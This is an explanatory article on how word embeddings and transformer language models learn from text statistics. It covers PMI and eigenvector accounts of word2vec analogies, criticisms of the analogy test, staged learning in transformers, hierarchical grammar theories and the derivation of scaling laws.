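The numerator is how often two words co-occur minus how often they would by chance. The denominator is the average of those two frequencies. For pairs that co-occur at close to the chance rate, M* is almost the same as PMI with natural logarithms, but unlike PMI, it is bounded.

| Observed ÷ expected co-occurrence | PMI | M* |
|---|---|---|
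| 0 | −∞ | −2 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 15 | 2.71 | 1.75 |

The limits matter because most pairs in a large vocabulary are rare or absent. A method that tries to reproduce enormous negative values for these pairs has little capacity left for the other pairs.

The best vectors for the simplified program come from the leading eigenvectors of M*, the patterns across the vocabulary that the matrix stretches most. If vₖ(i) is the weight of word i in pattern k, and λₖ is the factor by which M* stretches that pattern, then:

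coordinate k of word i = √λₖ × vₖ(i)

Rotating all the vectors together makes no difference, since it leaves every dot product the same. With 200 dimensions, the program learns the 200 strongest patterns.

The model also learns the patterns in order, strongest first. All vectors start out very short, and each pattern grows slowly, then quickly, then levels off at its final strength. This takes a time of about (1/λ) × ln(λ/s), where λ is the pattern's final strength and s is its small initial strength, so a pattern half as strong takes roughly twice as long. Karkada and colleagues proved this for vectors that start out aligned with the eigenvectors, and gave a less rigorous derivation for random starting values. Because weaker patterns are learned later, stopping training early has much the same effect as using fewer dimensions.

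A test of the theory used 2 billion words of Wikipedia and a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The strongest pattern in both the original and the simplified program picked out personal names, which are common in biographies. The next two were about government and geography. By the hundredth pattern, the words with the highest weights had no obvious connection.

| Method | Analogies solved | Correlation with human similarity ratings |
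|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 |
| simplified word2vec | 65.1% | 0.755 |
| leading eigenvectors of M* | 66.3% | 0.755 |
| decomposition of PMI, negative values set to 0 | 50.6% | 0.740 |
| decomposition of PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 |

The method in the third row involves no gradual training. A home computer can count the pairs, build M* and extract its eigenvectors in about ten minutes, and the result is nearly as good at analogies as word2vec. This is strong evidence that the pair counts already contain what word2vec learns about words. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives a similar account of simplified models that predict the next token, in which concepts also emerge as the main patterns in the training statistics.

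### Why king − man + woman lands near queen

Most explanations of analogies start from ratios of probabilities. *Crown* is common near both *king* and *queen*, so it doesn't help to tell them apart, while *beard* is more common near *king*. If gender has the same effect on the company of royal and ordinary people, then for any neighbouring word x:

P(x | king) / P(x | queen) ≈ P(x | man) / P(x | woman)

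Taking logarithms turns the ratios into differences. Because PMI(king, x) is the logarithm of P(x | king) / P(x), and P(x) cancels out, the equation becomes

PMI(king, x) − PMI(queen, x) ≈ PMI(man, x) − PMI(woman, x)

Rearranging it gives *king* − *man* + *woman* ≈ *queen* for whole rows of the PMI table. This does not explain why the analogy also holds for vectors with a few hundred dimensions, which reproduce the table with large errors.

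In *RAND-WALK*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2015) proposed a model of how text is generated. A topic vector changes slowly, and each step adds a word to the text. The probability of a word is proportional to e raised to the dot product of its vector and the topic vector, so two words tend to co-occur if their vectors point towards the same topics. By averaging over all topics, they derived that the PMI of two words is approximately the dot product of their vectors divided by the number of dimensions.

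The derivation requires word vectors to spread out evenly in all directions. Arora and colleagues noted that the approximation error is often larger than the gap between an analogy's right answer and the runner-up, which should make analogies fail. In their account, analogies still work because the vectors have few dimensions. There are many more words than dimensions, so each vector has to fit thousands of PMI values at once, and much of the error averages out.

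Allen and Hospedales gave a different proof in *Analogies Explained* (2019). It is based on when one word can paraphrase a combination of others, and it includes explicit terms for the error.

In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) object to the assumption that word vectors are evenly spread. The assumption implies that all the important patterns in the PMI table are equally strong, but in Wikipedia their strengths vary widely. It also doesn't explain why the strongest patterns have recognisable meanings.

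Their own model assumes instead that each word has a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, and that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. In the simplest version, both values of an attribute are equally common. Two words that agree on the attribute co-occur 1 + s times as often as they otherwise would, and two words that differ co-occur 1 − s times as often, where s measures how strongly the attribute influences the text.

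Suppose s is 0.5 for royal and 0.2 for female. *King* and *queen* agree on royal and differ on female, so they co-occur 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times as often as they would by chance. *King* and *woman* differ on both, so their ratio is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Each cell below shows this ratio, with its natural logarithm, the PMI, in brackets.

| | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1.8 (0.59) | 1.2 (0.18) | 0.6 (−0.51) | 0.4 (−0.92) |
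| queen | 1.2 (0.18) | 1.8 (0.59) | 0.4 (−0.92) | 0.6 (−0.51) |
| man | 0.6 (−0.51) | 0.4 (−0.92) | 1.8 (0.59) | 1.2 (0.18) |
| woman | 0.4 (−0.92) | 0.6 (−0.51) | 1.2 (0.18) | 1.8 (0.59) |

In the *king* column, *king* − *man* + *woman* gives 0.59 + 0.51 − 0.92 = 0.18, which is the PMI of *queen* and *king*. The other three columns also match the row for *queen*. The same calculation with the ratios in the *king* column gives 1.8 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.6, but the ratio for *queen* is 1.2. It fails because the attributes multiply in the ratios. Taking the logarithm turns them into amounts that can be added and subtracted.

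The eigenvectors of the PMI table correspond to the attributes. One pattern gives 1 to *king* and *queen* and −1 to *man* and *woman*, and the table stretches it by a factor of 2.20. Another gives 1 to the two female words and −1 to the two male ones, with a factor of 0.81. (A third gives all four words the same weight and doesn't help to distinguish them.) Scaling the first two patterns to length 1 and applying the formula for coordinates gives each word a vector with two numbers:

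| | Royal | Female |
|---|---|---|
| king | 0.74 | −0.45 |
| queen | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| man | −0.74 | −0.45 |
| woman | −0.74 | 0.45 |

Subtracting *man* from *king* and adding *woman* gives (0.74, 0.45), exactly the vector for *queen*. Two dimensions are enough because the combination of royal and female has no pattern of its own in the PMI table. It does have one in the table of ratios, with a factor of 0.4, compared with 2 for royal and 0.8 for female. Vectors from the ratios therefore solve analogies only if they leave out this weaker pattern. Korchinski and colleagues found a similar difference on Wikipedia, where vectors from logarithms did better at analogies than vectors from ratios.

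Real vocabularies don't contain a word for every combination of attributes. To test whether these gaps affect analogies, Korchinski and colleagues simulated a language with 12 attributes, which allows 4,096 words, then deleted 85 per cent of the words at random and added noise to the counts. The vectors still solved nearly all the analogies. Their model leaves out words with several meanings, such as *bank*, and attributes that depend on other attributes, such as being a mammal, which only animals can be.

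### Analogies without the pairs

Word2vec might instead learn each relation from sentences that state it, such as "Madrid is the capital of Spain". To test this, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, retrained word2vec for each relation on a 3-billion-word corpus of web text, after removing every sentence that contained both words of any pair in the test. In a stricter version, they removed every sentence that contained any two words from the relation's whole list, so that *Madrid* never shared a sentence with *France* either. They then added other sentences, each containing one of the words, to keep the words about as frequent as before.

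| Relation | Full corpus | Pairs removed | Stricter removal, with replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| capitals of the world | 49.4% | 31.3% | 33.6% |
| US city and state | 14.1% | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| family and gender | 91.1% | 85.0% | 72.9% |
| country and nationality | 86.4% | 80.2% | 83.1% |
| average of all six relations | 51.9% | 43.7% | 42.7% |

Most of the ability remains, so it must come mainly from other sentences. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the program learns features of the individual words. For example, *Madrid* still occurs with words for government buildings and city life even when it never occurs with *Spain*.

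But the loss for capitals is substantial. After the removal, the program ranked *Barcelona* first, *Valencia* second and *Madrid* fifth as answers to "Australia is to Canberra as Spain is to what?" This suggests that it could still identify large Spanish cities but had lost some of the evidence about which one is the capital. Direct association seems to matter more for a particular fact like this than for an attribute such as gender, which affects the contexts of many words.

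The model of Korchinski and colleagues explains why the removal does so little damage. Setting the PMI of *king* and *queen*, and of *man* and *woman*, to 0 in the four-word table erases the evidence from the gender pairs. This weakens the royal pattern from 2.20 to 2.01 and strengthens the female pattern from 0.81 to 0.99, but the patterns themselves stay the same, and the new pattern that appears has a factor of only 0.18. Vectors that use the two strong patterns still solve the analogy exactly, because other cells, such as those for *king* and *woman* and for *queen* and *man*, contain the same information about gender.

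This removal changes a quarter of the table, but with 12 attributes and 4,096 words, removing one partner per word would change only one cell in 4,096. The factors of the leading patterns grow in proportion to the number of words, while the disturbance grows at most with the square root of that number, which is 64 here. The leading eigenvectors can therefore change less as the vocabulary grows. The removal can still distort weak patterns, and Korchinski and colleagues found that vectors with very many dimensions pick up noise from it and eventually get worse at analogies.

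### Scales of size and danger

If *woman* − *man* gives a direction for gender, other differences should give directions for other properties. The McGovern Institute's *What words can convey* describes how Gabriel Grand, Idan Blank and colleagues (2022) tested this with 300-dimensional GloVe vectors. They drew a line from *small* to *large* and found where each animal falls on it, which amounts to taking the dot product of the animal's vector with *large* − *small*. They then compared the order of the animals with ratings from human volunteers.

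They did this for more than 50 combinations of a category and a scale, such as animals by size or by danger, and the vectors ordered the words much as the volunteers did. Dolphins and tigers, for example, are close together on the line for size but far apart on the lines for danger and wetness. A single cosine between *dolphin* and *tiger* can't show this, but comparing their vectors along one direction at a time can.

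### What the analogy test measures

Analogy scores look better than they should because the standard test excludes the words in the question from the possible answers. The answer to *king* − *man* + *woman*, for example, is the word closest to the resulting point, other than *king*, *man* and *woman*. Mikolov and colleagues stated this rule in 2013, and Chiang and colleagues and Karkada and colleagues followed it. In real vectors the difference between *woman* and *man* is often small, so adding it to *king* gives a point that is still closest to *king*. *Queen* may then be chosen only because it is the nearest word left.

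Malvina Nissim, Rik van Noord and Rob van der Goot (2020) showed that the rule can be misleading in research on bias. In "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", the rule prevents the program from returning *doctor*, so it returns another word. If that word is a stereotype, readers may take it as evidence of prejudice in the text, even though the rule excluded the neutral answer.

Plain similarity can also produce right answers. If all vectors have length 1, the program is looking for the word x with the highest value of

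cos(x, king) − cos(x, man) + cos(x, woman)

*Queen* can score well because it is similar to *king* and to *woman*, whether or not the two differences are parallel. Chiang and colleagues note in their review of the criticism that Tal Linzen (2016) found simple nearest-neighbour searches did about as well as the full calculation on some types of analogy. Anna Rogers and colleagues (2017) also documented failures of the test.

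But similarity probably isn't the whole explanation. In the comparison by Karkada and colleagues, word2vec and the decomposition of PMI without negative values matched human similarity ratings almost equally well (0.744 and 0.740), but word2vec solved 68 per cent of analogies and the decomposition solved 51 per cent. Both benefited from the same rule about input words.

Louis Fournier and colleagues (2020) tested this more directly by measuring whether the differences point the same way. They found that the differences for pairs in the same relation are usually closer to perpendicular than to parallel. These differences are still more closely aligned than those for mismatched pairs, so the regularity exists, but it is weak.

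Karkada and colleagues reached a compatible result by taking about 30 word pairs, such as *went* and *going*, for each relation and calculating the difference between the two vectors in each pair. Within a relation, the differences behaved like random vectors with one shared direction added. That direction came mostly from a few strong patterns, several of which concerned history or change over time, while the many weaker patterns contributed mostly noise. Relations with a stronger shared direction relative to the noise also had higher analogy scores.

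The exact parallelogram of *king*, *queen*, *man* and *woman* is therefore an idealisation. In real vectors, a relation is a tendency shared by many pairs, and a program can still get an analogy right when the fit is poor, as long as no other word is closer. The ratings of size and danger don't depend on the rule about input words, because Grand and colleagues compared human judgements with the positions of all the words on a line.

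## How transformers went from word pairs to sentence structure, 2017 to 2026

Word2vec gives a word the same vector in every sentence, and its vectors reflect only how often pairs of words occur together. The next word in a sentence often depends on a particular combination of earlier words, and there are far too many combinations to count. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token sequences, and a corpus of a trillion tokens can contain at most one in 300 billion of them.

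Most runs of words missing from the training data are nonsense, but many are good English. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) tested language models on more than 110,000 words in ordinary web sentences, none of which appeared in the models' training data. When a context is new, a program that counts n-grams has to fall back on a shorter one. After "The mechanic who sold me the tyres also checked the", it may have to predict the next word from "checked the" alone, which could just as well come before *spelling*.

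### How attention combines words

The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, computes its predictions instead of looking them up in a table. It starts with a vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a calculation called attention combines the information at each position with information from the positions before it.

Each position first computes three new vectors from its current one: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key is a score for how much the first should take from the second. The layer turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

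weight of position i = e^(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(q · kⱼ)

Here q is the query of the position that gathers information, kᵢ is the key of position i, and the sum runs over all the positions the gathering position can draw on. The layer multiplies each position's value by its weight, adds up the results and adds the total to the gathering position's vector.

Suppose a model has to continue "The mechanic checked the", and the scores for the four words are 0, 3, 2 and 0. The weights are then about 3, 68, 25 and 3 per cent. The vector at the second *the* previously held little more than the information that a noun is likely to follow, but now it also contains information about a mechanic and checking. In most transformers, a small neural network then transforms the vector at each position separately, which helps the layer respond to combinations of features.

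These calculations let the model treat different contexts alike. If *mechanic* and *repairman* have similar vectors, they also have similar keys and values, so "The repairman checked the" produces nearly the same activations as "The mechanic checked the". A model trained on only one of these phrases can still make sensible predictions for the other. The next layer does the same with vectors that already contain information about neighbouring words, so it can compare phrases as the first layer compares words. After several layers, two contexts with no words in common can have similar activations.

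### Short patterns before long ones

A new transformer has random parameters and can't do any of this. Early in training, its predictions resemble those of a simple table of counts. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, showed this with Pythia, a family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and copies saved throughout training. They generated artificial text much as Shannon had, choosing each token either by its overall frequency or by how often it follows the previous token, and then measured the saved models' loss on this text.

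The loss reached a low point between steps 64 and 256 of training, earlier for text based on single-token frequencies than for text based on pairs. It then rose until about step 1,024, which suggests that the models were starting to use longer patterns in their predictions, which the artificial text didn't contain. Later the loss fell again, especially in the larger models. By then they could apparently infer a passage's statistics while processing it, since their predictions improved towards the end of each passage. The loss showed no such rise on text based on runs of three or four tokens, although for runs of three it levelled off at about the same time as the rise.

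Michaelov and colleagues found a similar sequence in 1,418 saved models, which included transformers and two other types of network, Mamba and RWKV. At each stage of training, they compared the probabilities a model gave to words in real sentences with the probabilities from n-gram counts. The correlation peaked first for single-word frequencies, then for pairs, and so on up to runs of five. All three types of network went through these phases, so the cause is probably the task of predicting text rather than something specific to attention.

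They also tried to reproduce the models' predictions from three measures: a word's frequency, its probability given the previous four words, and its similarity to the context. The third is the cosine between the word's static vector and the average vector of the words before it, so it reflects indirect association. A weighted sum of the three explained the most variation in the models' log-probabilities early in training, when it peaked at 86 to 98 per cent. After the first steps, it always explained at least half. Similarity to the context improved the fit even when the other two measures were already included.

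Any good predictor will agree with n-gram counts much of the time, because the counts are often right, so this agreement doesn't mean that a trained model is mostly an n-gram table. The three measures also explained least in the largest models late in training, when those models were starting to do better than small ones on standard tests. The part of their predictions that simple statistics don't explain may therefore be the more important part.

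### What the first training steps write into the weights

At each training step, the program calculates the gradient, which is how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the first steps for a transformer whose layers contain attention but no other networks. It proves that if the parameters start close to zero, their early values depend mainly on three tables of corpus statistics.

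The first table records how often each token directly follows each other token. In TinyStories, a corpus of simple children's stories, it links *red* to *ball*, *dress* and *truck*. The second is the first table multiplied by a copy of itself with rows and columns swapped, which compares tokens by the tokens that come before them. It links *happy* to *sad*, *excited* and *scared*, which can replace it in a sentence. The third records which tokens tend to appear anywhere earlier in the passage, and links *fish* to *pond*, *lake* and *water*. The first and third tables contain direct associations, and the second contains indirect ones.

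The tables enter different parts of the model at different speeds:

| Part of the model | Main source of its early values | Growth with the number of steps s |
|---|---|---|
| output weights, which turn vectors into predictions | first table | s |
| value weights, which determine what attention passes on | first and third tables | about s² |
| attention weights, which determine the scores | all three tables | about s⁴ |

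A transformer first learns pairs of adjacent tokens, as in the experiments with Pythia, and later learns where to direct its attention. It learns in this order because its parts depend on each other. Changing what attention passes on can't improve a prediction until the output weights can use it, and changing the attention scores has no effect until attention has something useful to pass on.

Im and colleagues checked the formulas on a three-layer model with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. With a low learning rate (the size of each step), the cosine between the predicted and actual weights stayed above 0.998 for 100 passes through the data. With a learning rate ten times higher, it was at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100. By then the loss had fallen from 8.00, equivalent to guessing blindly among 3,000 words, to 5.35, equivalent to guessing blindly among about 210. The formulas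 thus describe a model that still predicts poorly. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the internal associations also matched the three tables closely at first, then diverged, starting in the earlier layers.

The second table groups words that can replace each other. Such groups can be broad, like nouns, or narrow, like names of fruit. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) examines which kind a transformer learns first. It uses an invented language in which every sentence contains a word from each of four categories, M, N, P and Q, in that order. Each category has 40 words. Q is divided into two subcategories of 20 words, and each subcategory is divided into two groups of 10. The earlier words in a sentence determine which group of 10 the Q word comes from.

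In one model, the vectors separated into the broad categories by step 24,000, into subcategories by step 69,000 and into the smallest groups by step 134,000. On average, the predictions of 100 other models followed the same order. At step 15,000, one of these models ranked all 40 Q words above every other word where a Q word was due, but mixed the four groups together. It gave some combinations that never occur in the language a higher probability than some that do.

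Word2vec also learns its strongest patterns first, and a distinction that affects every sentence makes a stronger pattern than one that affects only some. But the models in this experiment had one layer and only four numbers per word vector, so they had little room for fine distinctions. Larger models trained on real text might not learn in such separate stages.

### Merging phrases that mean the same

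None of these results explains how a model gets from words to phrases and from phrases to sentences. *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (Cagnetta and Wyart, 2024) proposed a mechanism that relies on correlations between correlations. It studied artificial grammars in which hidden symbols generate the words, and the learner is given only the words. A hidden symbol is like an English speaker's choice to mention a person, which the speaker might then word as "the old man" or "my grandfather".

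An invented language about the weather shows how this works. Each passage describes the morning in two words and the afternoon in two words, then ends with *umbrella* or *sunglasses*. Bad weather appears as "dark clouds" or "black sky", and fine weather as "bright sun" or "clear sky", with each phrase equally likely. The morning and afternoon are each bad half the time, independently. A day is wet if the weather is bad in either half and dry if it is fine in both. The passage ends with *umbrella* on 90 per cent of wet days and 10 per cent of dry days.

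The first step is to compare the morning phrases by how often *umbrella* follows:

| Morning phrase | Passages ending in *umbrella* |
|---|---|
| dark clouds | 90% |
| black sky | 90% |
| bright sun | 50% |
| clear sky | 50% |

The figure for fine mornings is 50 per cent because half of them lead to a bad afternoon. "Dark clouds" and "black sky" have the same figure as each other because the ending depends on the weather, not the wording. A learner can therefore merge them into one symbol, "bad", and the other two phrases into "fine", without knowing what the words mean. It has to compare whole phrases because *sky* occurs in both kinds of phrase, and passages with *sky* in the morning end in *umbrella* 70 per cent of the time, the same as the average for all passages.

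The afternoon phrases can be merged in the same way. The learner then repeats the comparison one level up, with the merged symbols in place of words:

| Morning and afternoon | Passages ending in *umbrella* |
|---|---|
| bad, bad | 90% |
| bad, fine | 90% |
| fine, bad | 90% |
| fine, fine | 10% |

The first three combinations behave alike, so the learner merges them into a symbol for a wet day. It has reduced 16 possible descriptions to four combinations and then to two kinds of day. Even if "black sky, bright sun" had never occurred in the corpus, the learner would still predict *umbrella*, because both phrases occurred in other combinations.

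Harris compared *oculist* and *eye-doctor* in much the same way, by the words that appear around each. The theory adds that the result of one comparison becomes the material for the next. But each comparison needs a measurable correlation. If *umbrella* appeared only with days on which exactly one half was bad, every morning phrase would have the same figure and the first step would fail, as with the words A, B and C in the earlier example of many-word statistics. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) note in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* that learning becomes virtually impossible when a long sequence comes from rules designed to remove the useful correlations.

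### How much text each level needs

Cagnetta and Wyart used grammars with random rules to calculate how much data this takes. Each level has v symbols. Each symbol can turn into any of m different groups of s symbols on the level below, and no two symbols share a group. With v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, a sentence with three levels has eight tokens, and the learner has to predict the last token from the other seven.

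Tokens that come from the same symbol one level up are strongly correlated. If their nearest common symbol is one level higher, the typical correlation is 8 times weaker, because more random choices lie between them. The random error in a measured correlation shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, so a correlation 8 times weaker takes 64 times as many examples to detect. The number of example sentences needed for level ℓ is approximately

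P(ℓ) = v × m^(2ℓ − 1) / (1 − m/v^(s − 1))

For the first level, this gives 32 × 8 / 0.75 ≈ 341. The table compares these figures with the number of different word sequences an n-gram program would have to collect. It also gives the average number of words that can still come last once the learner uses the available context. The fourth row is for a grammar with one more level.

| Level | Preceding tokens used | Possible last words | Examples needed with merging | Sequences to collect without merging |
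|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8.7 | 341 | 256 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.1 | 22,000 | 16,000 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.7 | 1.4 million | 67 million |
| 4 | 15 | 1.4 | 89 million | 1.1 quadrillion |

Merging has no advantage over counting for the first two levels. Counting needs about 50 times as many examples as merging at the third level, and more than 12 million times as many at the fourth. Each new level doubles the length of the context and multiplies the data needed for merging by 64. For counting, the multiplier itself grows with each level.

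Cagnetta and Wyart trained three-layer transformers on the eight-token grammar with training sets of different sizes. As the training set grew, the loss fell in steps at roughly the predicted sizes. Models that received only part of the context stopped improving at the corresponding step.

Researchers also tested whether networks merge phrases, using convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring positions layer by layer. They replaced a group of tokens with another group standing for the same hidden symbol. Once the training set had reached the predicted size, this swap barely changed the activations in the deeper layers, but changing the hidden symbol still changed them. This is good evidence that the networks represent the hidden symbols, but there is no proof that ordinary training has to find them this way.

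The theory predicts that networks learn one level after another, but whether they do may depend on the grammar. In *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026) trained two-layer transformers on four-token sentences with two levels of rules. In dense grammars, where each symbol can turn into many different pairs, the models first learned to predict the last token from its immediate neighbour, then made almost no progress for a long time before using the first two tokens. Doubling the vocabulary doubled the time for the first stage and multiplied the time for the second by about eight. In sparse grammars, where each symbol has only a few likely pairs, the models learned both levels together, and doubling the vocabulary multiplied the learning time by only about 1.4. It isn't known which case is closer to English.

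### Why depth matters

In the weather example, a learner has to merge phrases before it can compare combinations of them. A network with several layers can do the merging in one layer and the comparing in a later one, but a network with only one layer between input and output has nowhere to store the intermediate result.

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, measured the difference with a related task, naming the symbol at the top of the tree. Networks with one hidden layer had to train on a sizeable fraction of all possible inputs, so they hardly generalised. Networks deeper than the grammar needed only about c × m^L examples, where c is the number of top symbols and L the number of levels. If c, v and m are all 8, and three levels of pairs produce eight tokens, there are 16.8 million possible inputs, but the formula for deep networks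 gives only 4,096. Deep networks also failed when the training method left their internal features almost unchanged.

How a network shares information between positions also affects how efficiently it learns from data. A convolutional network uses the same weights at every position, so what it learns about a phrase in one place applies everywhere. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) predicted that this lets it use stronger correlations than a transformer can, and found that it did improve faster with more data. But the paper's grammars always produce the same regular tree, which suits a convolutional network particularly well. In real sentences, related words can be almost any distance apart, and attention can connect them directly.

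### How well real language fits

Unlike in these grammars, phrases in English vary in length, some expressions are much more common than others, and the same words can belong to different structures. In "The complex houses married soldiers", a reader may at first take *houses* for a noun, although it is the verb. Parley and colleagues extended the theory to grammars with this kind of ambiguity, in which a symbol can turn into either two or three symbols. The learner then also has to work out where each phrase begins and ends. Correlations with the symbol at the top of the tree still made this possible, and the amount of data that convolutional networks and transformers needed grew as the theory predicted. During training, however, the networks received the top symbol for every sentence, which a language model doesn't get.

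If the correlation between tokens weakens with distance, a small corpus contains enough evidence only for short-range correlations, so a longer context should not help until the corpus is large enough. This prediction doesn't require text to have a tree structure. Cagnetta and Wyart tested it on Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles, with single characters as tokens. In Shakespeare, doubling the distance weakened the correlation by a factor of about 2.6, so measuring the correlation at twice the distance takes about seven times as much text. Transformers limited to short contexts stopped improving at corpus sizes that fitted this estimate, and the same reasoning leads to predictions about scaling laws. The result supports the link between correlations and usable context, but structures other than trees could also produce correlations that weaken in this way.

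Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Tree?*, tested the tree structure more directly by building a language model around it. Their "tree-gram" combines neighbouring positions, mostly in pairs, then repeatedly combines the results until one vector represents the whole context. With a window of 32 tokens, this takes five levels. The model learns the hidden symbols from its training text, mainly 529 million tokens of TinyStories.

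With windows of up to about eight tokens, the tree-gram predicted the next token about as well as large neural networks did, which is probably close to the best possible. It did much better than other methods of estimating n-gram probabilities, and better than shallow transformers with the same number of parameters. Combining neighbouring phrases step by step therefore seems to capture most of what can be predicted from a short stretch of simple English. With longer windows, deep transformers did better. The tree-gram combines the same positions in every sentence, while attention can choose different ones for each sentence. Das and colleagues caution that their training method may also explain the gap, since researchers have had much less practice training tree-grams than training transformers.

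## Why more text and more parameters reveal weaker regularities, 2020 to 2026

A longer context helps a model only if its training corpus is large enough to show how distant words are related. Suppose that two particular words would appear 20 tokens apart by chance at one of every 10,000 positions, and that the true rate is 5 per cent higher. In a million positions, we would expect 100 such pairs by chance, give or take 10, so a true average of 105 can't be reliably distinguished from chance. In 100 million positions, we would expect 10,000 by chance, give or take 100, and the true average of 10,500 is clearly higher. Making the corpus 100 times as large reduces the random error from 10 per cent of the count to 1 per cent.

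Large corpora contain a huge number of weak regularities like this one. Each has little effect on a model's predictions, but together they lower the loss steadily enough that researchers can forecast it.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula for how loss falls as text, parameters or computation grow. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers of many sizes and found that loss followed a power law in each of the three. In a power law, each doubling of one quantity multiplies the other by a constant factor. When nothing else limited the model, doubling the text lowered the loss by about 6 per cent, and doubling the parameters lowered it by about 5 per cent.

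Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, combined text and parameters in one formula:

loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect model. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too few parameters and too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a floor of 1.69 in natural logarithms and exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for text. Their formula gives these values for two DeepMind models that took about the same amount of computation to train:

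| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited parameters | Loss from limited text | Total with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on most tests with a quarter of the parameters, because Gopher had been trained on too little text for its size. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to use most additional computation to train larger models. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) used transformers with only two layers to reproduce the disagreement between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's results, which depends largely on whether one counts the parameters that make up the word vectors. They also found that Hoffmann's formula often fits measured losses worse than other methods do and has little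 theoretical support.

Estimates of the exponent also depend on the floor. Suppose the floor is 2, and the loss falls from 3 to 2.5 to 2.25 with each tenfold increase in text. The excess loss, the part above the floor, halves each time, so it follows a power law with an exponent of 0.30. Someone who ignored the floor would see the loss fall by 17 per cent and then 10 per cent, and estimate exponents of 0.08 and 0.05. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that leaving out the floor can easily make an exponent look less than half its true size.

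### Deriving the exponent from the text

These laws describe how loss falls but don't explain the values of their exponents. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) derives the exponent for the amount of text from two statistics of the corpus. The theory covers models with enough parameters and training time that the amount of text is the only limit.

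The derivation starts with a table for each distance n. For every pair of tokens, the table gives how often the second occurs n positions after the first, minus how often it would by chance. The largest singular value of the table measures its strongest pattern, as in latent semantic analysis. This pattern weakens with distance roughly as a power law:

strength of correlation ≈ n^(−β)

The random error in the table falls as 1/√P, where P is the number of tokens in the corpus. A model can detect the correlation at distance n only if it is stronger than the error. Setting the two equal gives the longest distance at which the corpus shows a correlation:

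usable context ≈ P^(1/(2β))

The other statistic is how much context reduces the uncertainty about the next token. With n tokens of context, the uncertainty above the floor is approximately

excess uncertainty ≈ n^(−γ)

A model that can use only a limited context can't have a lower loss than the uncertainty that remains with that much context. Replacing n with the usable context gives the scaling law:

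excess loss ≈ P^(−γ/(2β))

The result also assumes that the model quickly learns to use the tokens within its usable context. Otherwise, its mistakes with nearby tokens, rather than the tokens beyond its reach, would determine how fast the loss falls. Cagnetta and colleagues expect n-gram tables and shallow networks to violate this assumption, while deep networks may meet it.

The table gives the measured values for TinyStories and for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, followed by what they imply:

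| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ, for uncertainty | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| β, for correlations | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| exponent of the loss, γ/(2β) | 0.185 | 0.141 |
| text needed to double the usable context | 3.4 times as much | 3.7 times as much |
| fall in excess loss when the usable context doubles | 20% | 17% |
| text needed to halve the excess loss | about 42 times as much | about 140 times as much |

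Loss falls slowly as the amount of text grows, because each doubling of the usable context requires more than three times as much text and removes only about a fifth of the excess loss. Halving the excess loss on TinyStories therefore takes about three doublings of the context.

Small errors in the exponents make a large difference to these estimates. The exponent for TinyStories has a margin of error of 0.013, so halving the excess loss could take 33 to 56 times as much text. For WikiText, the margin is 0.025 and the range is about 65 to 390 times.

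### Testing the prediction

The correlations can be calculated directly from counts, but nobody can count every context of 20 tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues trained models on increasing amounts of text and measured their loss at each context length. The loss can't be lower than the true uncertainty, so each model gives an upper limit on that uncertainty. For short contexts, these limits stopped changing as the corpus grew. On TinyStories, transformers modelled on OpenAI's GPT-2 and Meta's LLaMA gave similar values of γ, as did Mamba and a method that looks up matching sequences in the corpus. This agreement matters because the theory would be circular if γ reflected the properties of one kind of network.

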